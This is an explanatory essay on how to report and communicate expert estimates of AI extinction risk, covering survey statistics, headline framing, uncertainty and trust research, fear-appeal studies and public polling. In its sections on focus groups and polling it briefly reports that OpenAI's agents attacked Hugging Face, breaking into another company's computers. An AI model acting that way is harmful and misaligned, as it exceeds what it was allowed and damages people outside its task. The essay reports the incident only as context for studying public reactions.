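An expert can explain her estimate in a few sentences. She could say, "If companies carry on as they are, I think there's a 10% to 30% chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2040. People I respect are less worried, and taking their views into account, I'd say 5% to 15%. This is my judgement, and I haven't calculated it from data." If she thinks a treaty would lower the risk, she can add by how much.

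Hubinger's post did better than most by this standard. He named the event, gave a time span and made clear that he was speaking for himself. But "greater than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%, and he didn't say what he was assuming about how companies or governments would act. He could just as easily have written "by 2036" instead of "within the next decade", and fewer people would have thought they had four years left.

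## How to convey uncertainty and expert disagreement honestly

People who hear Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate will want to know whether other experts agree with him. They usually find out from a headline about a survey, and two accurate headlines about the same survey can give readers opposite impressions.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The survey that people cite most often is now three years old. In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated its 2022 poll on a larger scale, inviting researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those the emails reached. Most of them answered one of three questions about extinction:

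| How likely is it that... | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| the same happens because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| AI causes either outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. None of the questions asked about extinction alone, so a researcher who expected humanity to survive but lose all power could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

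When asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

Researchers might answer differently today, but it is hard to guess by how much. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave such AI a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, more than half of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher.

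### One set of answers, three headlines

Imagine a panel of ten researchers who put the risk at 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The panel is invented, but it has the same median (5%), mean (16.2%) and spread (the middle half runs from 1% to 20%) as the answers to the first question above. A journalist could truthfully write any of these headlines about it:

| Headline | Why it is true | What it leaves out |
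|---|---|---|
| "Half of experts see at least a 5% risk" | Six of the ten do | Four say 1% or less, and only one thinks catastrophe more likely than not |
| "Most experts think AI catastrophe unlikely" | Eight are below 50% | Four say 10% or more |
| "Experts put the risk at 16%" | 16.2% is the mean | Only three gave a figure that high, and two of them account for three-quarters of the total |

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the real survey in the first way. That version sounds alarming because "half of experts" is easier to remember than "5%", while the second sounds reassuring because people usually ignore things they consider unlikely.

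*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean answer to the third question, 14.4%, as extinction risk, but the question also covered loss of power. A reader who saw only the mean would not know that the typical answer was 5%.

One extra clause fixes most of this: "The typical answer was 5%, but more than four in ten said 10% or more."

### Who answered, and what they were asked

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. If other sceptics also declined, the results make the field look more worried than it is.

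Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey replied, so their answers could differ a lot from those of the whole group. Suppose 40% of those who replied gave a grim outcome at least a 10% chance. If everyone who didn't reply would have given it a lower chance, the true share among all those invited would be only 6%. If they would all have given it at least 10%, the share would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely in the invitation, offered $50 for taking it, and looked for signs that the people who replied were unusual, but found none that would change the results much. A 15% response rate is also normal for a survey this large. Even so, a writer who says "AI researchers think" is claiming more than one who says "researchers who replied to a survey think".

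A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% among people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University and were asked nearly the same question as the researchers before it began. In a group of forecasters that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes as roughly "junior AI professionals", three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A headline writer could easily call either group "people who follow AI closely".

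A survey's question matters as much as its sample. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that the survey "suggests not". But someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something more likely. In the 2023 survey, too, the scenario that the largest share of respondents (86%) thought deserved serious concern was the spread of false information, such as deepfakes.

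Even the format of the answer can change the result enormously. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Their typical answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but roughly one in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may give steadier answers, but a gap this large is a good reason to treat 5% as a rough indication.

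### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

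| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would be misleading because it omits the condition that progress is rapid. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, where the risk is 2%, should expect an overall risk of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. The medians also don't show how far the experts disagree.

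Forecasts also depend on the size of the disaster in question. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. So a writer could cite the same panel to claim either that experts expect an AI disaster or that they think one unlikely.

An earlier LEAP survey asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would classify AI progress in 2030, but the institute first reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be borderline might expect 28% of the panel to call it slow, without thinking there is a 28% chance that it will be slow. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the difference, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

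Surveys about policy need the same care. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted after the attack on Hugging Face, but the gap between 35% and "more than half" can't measure that shift because the two surveys asked different questions.

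### False balance and false consensus

False balance means presenting two sides as equals when the experts or the evidence strongly favour one of them. Broadcasters did this for years by putting a climate scientist opposite someone who denied that humans were warming the planet, which made viewers think scientists were evenly split. False consensus, the opposite fault, means presenting one group's view as that of the whole field.

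A debate about AI can be falsely balanced even if both guests are distinguished researchers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of the probability of doom from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun. A television debate between these two would leave out the view in the middle. In the 2023 survey, 64% of researchers gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

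A list of experts who agree can make a danger seem more widely accepted than it is. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Zeteo promised readers nine AI experts warning that AI could kill everyone very soon. The experts were real, but AI Impacts had contacted about 20,000 researchers. If only one in a hundred of them agreed with the warning, that would be 200 people, so finding nine who agree is almost no evidence of how common the view is.

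Lists of famous people have a similar problem, because people with strong opinions are more likely to be included. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists eleven people whose median estimate is 20%, four times the median in the survey.

It can also make the danger seem more widely dismissed than it is. "AI researchers aren't worried about extinction" would be a poor summary of the London survey, for the reason already given. But the survey team made a fair complaint, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the wide range of opinion in the field.

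Reporting the proportions correctly doesn't settle whose opinion should count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of the risk. The data fit two explanations. Worried researchers can say that the danger looks more serious on closer study, and sceptics can reply that people who already find the danger plausible are the ones who choose to study it.

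Past accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, had 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

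Climate coverage is an imperfect model for covering AI. Climate scientists agree because decades of measurements convinced them, so a journalist can reasonably give the few who disagree very little time. Neither side has that kind of evidence about extinction from AI. A journalist should report roughly how many experts hold each view, but should spend more time on their reasons than on the numbers.

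### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often worry that the public will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people.

In the first study, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

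Three more online experiments varied the wording and the topic. Pooling all four gave these changes in trust, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one:

| How people learned of the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The last experiment tested 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the uncertainty, but it didn't significantly reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results for COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people, giving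 a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

Giving a range won't convince everyone that a source is trustworthy. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which a range made 25% to 49% of people think the source was honest and competent, but made 8% to 20% think the opposite.

These results are encouraging for AI researchers, but only indirectly. The experiments dealt with facts about the present, which someone could in principle check, and the range in the BBC article was only 0.4 percentage points wide. Jan Leike's range for p(doom) was 80 points wide, and readers might react differently to that. Even so, a speaker who says "between 5% and 20%" will probably lose less trust than one who says "it's very uncertain", and will give people more information.

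An honest speaker should want people to lose some trust in the number, because an estimate of p(doom) deserves less trust than an unemployment rate. Trust in the speaker matters more, and giving a numerical range hardly affected it.

A speaker who gives a range should say whose uncertainty it describes. "5% to 20%" could mean that one researcher is unsure, or that several researchers are each confident of different answers.

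### How official reports word uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, assigns fixed probabilities to ordinary words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Its scientists also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

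The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports how likely an outcome is separately from how confident it is in that finding, so it can mention an extreme outcome without exaggerating it. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that, if emissions were very high, the sea would likely rise by roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. A council planning a sea wall needs to know both the likely range and the possible extreme.

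The IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty would work less well for extinction risk. A 5% chance would count as "very unlikely", which many television viewers would take to mean they needn't worry. Anyone who uses these terms for AI should give the number beside them and say just as prominently that confidence in it is low.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent for AI. About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first edition for governments and published it in January 2025. They gave no probability for the danger that AI might permanently escape human control. They wrote that experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time were incapable of it but disagreed about the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to need attention.

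This wording avoids both false consensus and false balance between two extremes. But it doesn't show how many experts are in each group, so a reader could imagine three equal groups or one large group and a few dissenters.

### Rewriting a headline

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* ran two days of news into one headline. It was better than many, because it attributed the estimate to an Anthropic safety researcher and included the ten-year deadline. But people who repeat a headline tend to drop the attribution, leaving a bare claim: "There is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years." An accurate version needs about three sentences:

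Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans by 2036. This is his personal judgement, and nobody can check it against past cases. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers typically put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%, with no deadline, and more than four in ten put it at 10% or higher. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. Forecasters who have studied the question still disagree by a factor of a hundred or more.

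Shortening this to "Hubinger says 10%, most researchers say 5%" would make him look only twice as worried as his colleagues, although his estimate covers ten years and theirs had no deadline. The researchers who considered the next 100 years also gave a median of 5%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per decade, so Hubinger's minimum is roughly twenty times the typical estimate. An editor with room for only one sentence should keep the first, which contains no claim about other researchers' views.

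## Whether grim messages harm people or move them to act

The three positions on grim forecasts rest partly on guesses about how listeners will react. MIRI expects alarmed citizens to press for a shutdown, while Yann LeCun expects them to get depressed and give up. Dario Amodei thinks they need a good future to work towards. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages, mostly about health, and a few researchers have now tested messages about AI.

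### Why theory expects some frightening messages to fail

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model in which people who receive one first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat worries them, they consider whether they can do anything about it; otherwise they ignore the message.

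Whether a grim message harms people or moves them to act depends on two beliefs: that they can do what the message suggests (self-efficacy) and that doing it would help (response efficacy). An efficacy message supports one or both of these beliefs. A leaflet about breast cancer might support both by explaining how to book a scan and saying that doctors can usually treat a tumour they find early.

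People who feel threatened tend to deal with the danger if they feel able to act, in this case by booking the scan. If they feel helpless, they may instead deal with their fear by denying or avoiding the message, according to the summary of the model in *From Emotion to Expression* (2026). *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) later pooled the available experiments and found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with strong efficacy messages, and provoked the most defensive reactions with weak ones.

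The model predicts that many ordinary readers of Jacob Coxon's thread would look away because they could do nothing about the threat, and that lab researchers would be less likely to do so.

### What the experiments on fear found

The largest test of these ideas is by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, who combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour, measured in standard deviations:

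| Messages | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| With an efficacy message | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy message | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asking for a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asking for a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal did better than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

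Efficacy messages roughly doubled the effect of fear appeals, as Witte's model predicts. But fear appeals still worked a little without them, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. This is evidence against LeCun's claim that frightened people give up.

However, an average can hide people who responded badly. In one small experiment in the collection, a fear appeal about bulimia had an effect of −0.60 with a weak efficacy message and +1.40 with a strong one. Each result came from only 22 people, so chance may explain much of the gap. The doubling could also partly reflect other differences between the studies that included efficacy messages and those that didn't.

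Making a moderately frightening message more frightening made no difference on average, although only 21 samples tested this. A speaker who has already said that AI might kill everyone may therefore gain nothing by describing how the listener's children would die.

These results are hard to apply to AI because about four in five of the samples dealt with health, where people can usually protect themselves. A woman who has a scan benefits even if nobody else does, but one letter to a legislator does almost nothing unless thousands of other people write too. A speaker can honestly tell listeners that writing is easy, which supports self-efficacy, but can't promise that it will make them safer. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.45.

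The result for one-time actions is more encouraging, because signing a petition or voting for a candidate takes much less effort than exercising every week.

### Which messages about AI people find most compelling

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

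Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last of the six overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win laws, such as mandatory safety testing, that also reduce catastrophic risks. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on these issues, and they want governments to address extinction risk, so they had no obvious reason to make it look like a weak campaign theme.

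But their method only ranks the messages. Suppose 2% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 4% after reading about extinction and 6% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled the number of signatures. Even if no message persuaded anybody, one theme would still come first. The test also recorded what people said would move them to act, which may differ from what actually would. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

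A ranking also gives every respondent equal weight, but a movement may depend on a few very committed people. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act. They consider these people unusual, which is probably right, but MIRI could reply that a campaign needs such people.

They suggest the result was poor because reminders of death make people defensive, an idea from terror management theory, though they admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions on other threats and found no support for them. Messages that mentioned death had a smaller effect when measured the same day (0.16, against 0.34 for other messages), but the margins of error overlapped, and neither figure comes from messages about everyone dying.

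### What changed after the Hugging Face attack

The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack may have made catastrophe easier to imagine. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

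For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a plain account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They stopped dismissing warnings of future catastrophe as fearmongering, and several compared the story to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but gives no figure. It also changed the script in other ways, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it didn't randomly assign people to the two versions. The attack is the most likely reason for the difference, but the focus groups can't prove it.

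This fits Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no evidence. Listeners who distrust technology executives have little reason to accept the executives' p(doom), but they can judge for themselves whether an AI system breaking into another company's computers is alarming.

Participants in July supported all six of the policies that Engagious described, such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If voters in general do too, campaigners who want only those policies may not need a grim forecast, though MIRI, which wants a worldwide shutdown, still might. Participants also disbelieved many of the claims in an optimistic script about AI transforming health, food production and the economy, so people who lead with hope can't assume that promises of cures will reassure their audience.

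### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi ran the three experiments on distraction between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none.

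Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation rose slightly, by 0.18 points, rather than falling as it should have if the headlines distracted people. In the second, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

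People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they can't show whether talk of extinction diverts research money or regulators' time. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article doesn't give the result, which would have been useful evidence of whether such headlines lead people to act.

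### How far one text or talk can change people's minds

Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, and questioned them before and after they read it (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). After reading, participants had a gloomier view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed people's views of AI's effect on society than if it hadn't, and about 37 times more likely if it had changed their confidence in testing than if it hadn't.

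The loss of confidence in testing should worry campaigners, because safety testing is one of the main remedies they propose. A text that makes people doubt it may both raise the perceived threat and lower response efficacy, a combination that is risky in Witte's model. But the readers may have learned something true, since researchers have good reasons to doubt that current tests are enough. The study can't show whether the doubt made anyone less willing to act.

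Hou and colleagues found no clear evidence that the packet changed people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI. They compared each reader's answers before and after reading it but had no comparison group that read something else, so some of the changes they measured could come from answering similar questions twice.

The Harvard event in March 2026 had the same weakness. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people didn't change their answer.

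Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Either newcomers learned something the experts already knew, or they were less able to spot weak arguments. Kestin and Soares wrote the survey themselves, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answers he would like.

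Shorter timelines may alarm people less than speakers assume. In March 2024, researchers told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People might respond differently to a deadline for extinction, but the result is a reason not to exaggerate how near that deadline is in the hope of rousing them.

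### What Americans told pollsters after September 2026

POLITICO and the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's thread, and found that 63% thought AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Landymore (2026) gave the same poll a stronger headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the risk that people saw as "moderate", and someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

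Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which helps explain why those leaders' warnings did poorly with conservatives in the focus groups.

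In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted the companies to slow development and 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% said in October that AI was developing too fast.

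Most of the concern in these numbers predates the September warnings. In March, 57% of people in a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026) already said AI was moving too fast. The seven-point gap between that figure and October's could come from the warnings, the Hugging Face attack, or the two pollsters' different methods. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September and found little change in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53% in September). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives a different impression. Both can be right, since people may become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their minds about how AI affects their daily lives.

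Wording also affects how many people say they support government oversight of AI. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, tested several ways of asking about it in *The AI Safety Majority*. A majority supported oversight under every wording, but support ranged from 59% to 78%.

### From worry to action

People can tell a pollster that AI might kill everyone without acting on it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. About 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

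About 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. If belief in the danger drove political priorities, the gap should have been much larger.

One explanation is that people don't care. Another, based on Witte's model, is that people push the subject out of their minds when they see no way to help. Some may also have given the pollster answers they didn't firmly believe. The poll came before the September warnings, and voters may have changed their priorities since.

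In experiments on other political topics, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found no correlation between AI systems' effects on people's attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mainly among people who already did. If grim forecasts work the same way, a talk that raises newcomers' estimates may produce few letters to Congress, and a message that changes nobody's mind may still bring committed supporters out to march.

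But a frightening story can reach the political agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as an example. They argue that it worked because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The Hugging Face attack may have begun to give people a comparable memory involving AI.

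The reactions of powerful people after Coxon's thread are the easiest to trace. Common Dreams reported that by 16 September Senator Chris Van Hollen was calling for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. It is harder to tell what ordinary readers did, because posts urging people to call their legislators don't show that anyone called. Records of calls and letters to congressional offices, attendance at protests and the reasons voters give for their choices would be better evidence than another poll about fear. Researchers would still have to separate the thread's effect from the effects of the attack, the anger over data centres and an election campaign.

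### Whether the messages themselves cause distress

Fear appeals frighten people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that in the 71 samples where researchers asked about fear, people who saw a fear appeal reported a full standard deviation more of it than the comparison group. That is more than three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They caution that the figure describes the particular messages in those studies, and most of those messages concerned familiar dangers.

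A few minutes of fear is not necessarily harmful, especially if it leads someone to do something useful. Critics of grim forecasts worry about distress that lasts, as it did for some members of PauseAI's chat group. Much of the evidence about this distress can't show what caused it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts AI harms that people describe in social media comments, lists "existential threat narratives" as one trigger of anxiety, alongside rapid technological change and fear of losing work. The commenters may be right about the cause, but they can't know how they would have felt without the forecasts.

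Surveys of anxious people can't establish whether grim forecasts caused their anxiety. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which 41% of American workers, and 50% of younger ones, worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete. Those workers might have read frightening predictions, but they might also have watched their employer replace a colleague. Anxious people may also seek out grim forecasts, so a link between reading them and feeling anxious could run in either direction.

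Neither of the two studies that came closest to testing this measured distress. Hou and colleagues gave people a packet about catastrophe and asked them about responsibility, control, jobs, testing and society. The Harvard survey covered probability, confidence and priorities. Adding a short anxiety questionnaire to either one would have taken little effort.

### An experiment that could show the cause

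A researcher could separate the effect of the forecast from that of the efficacy message by randomly assigning people to four groups:

| | No efficacy message | Efficacy message |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary article about AI** | Group A | Group B |
| **Grim forecast** | Group C | Group D |

Everyone would fill in a standard anxiety questionnaire before reading, right afterwards, a week later and a month later. They would also get a chance to write to their representative, and the researcher would count the letters they sent.

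If group C ended up more anxious than group A, the forecast would have caused the difference, because chance alone decided who read it. The later questionnaires would show whether the anxiety lasted. Comparing groups C and D would show whether telling people what they can do calms them, moves them to act, or both. Group D should write more letters than group C if Witte's model is right, and group C should write fewer than group A if LeCun's claim is right.

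With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on anxiety. Testing whether an efficacy message changes the forecast's effect by that much would take about 800 people in each of four groups. The total of 3,200 is fewer than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

If a regular survey had measured anxiety before and after 8 September, researchers could also compare how it changed among people who saw Coxon's thread and among similar people who didn't. Suppose average anxiety on a ten-point scale rose from 4.0 to 4.6 among those who saw it and from 3.9 to 4.2 among the others. The thread's estimated effect would be 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3 points. This assumes that without the thread, anxiety would have risen equally in both groups. That is doubtful, because heavy users of X, who were more likely to see the thread,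 also see more bad news of other kinds.

Neither method is good at detecting rare but serious harm. If a grim forecast pushed one reader in 10,000 into a mental health crisis, an audience of 100 million would include 10,000 such cases. The experiment with 3,200 people would probably include none, since only half of them would read the forecast.

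## When experts voice despair in public

Most of the messages in those experiments described a danger. Some AI researchers go further and tell the public that they have almost no hope of averting it.

Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95%. One gives the number and explains it. The other says "we're finished", which also implies that nothing anyone does will matter.

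The claim that effort is useless can be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if everyone now working on the problem carries on, and 5% if half of them quit. An expert whose despair persuades half of them to quit has halved humanity's chances. A speaker who voices hopelessness therefore needs grounds for thinking both that the danger is great and that effort is useless.

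### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments.

It sounds like surrender, but Yudkowsky defined dignity as something people could earn only by improving the odds. He measured it in the log-odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, then:

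**log-odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))**

Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a series of projects each adds one bit:

| Bits added | Odds of survival | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 512 to 999 | 33.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |

The first project raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, so someone thinking in percentages might not bother with it. The tenth adds almost 17 points, but only because the other nine came before it. In log-odds, each project adds the same amount and giving up adds nothing. Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous" when an imaginary questioner in the post asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle.

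Ordinary arithmetic also favours the first project, since a tenth of a percentage point is worth about eight million lives on average.

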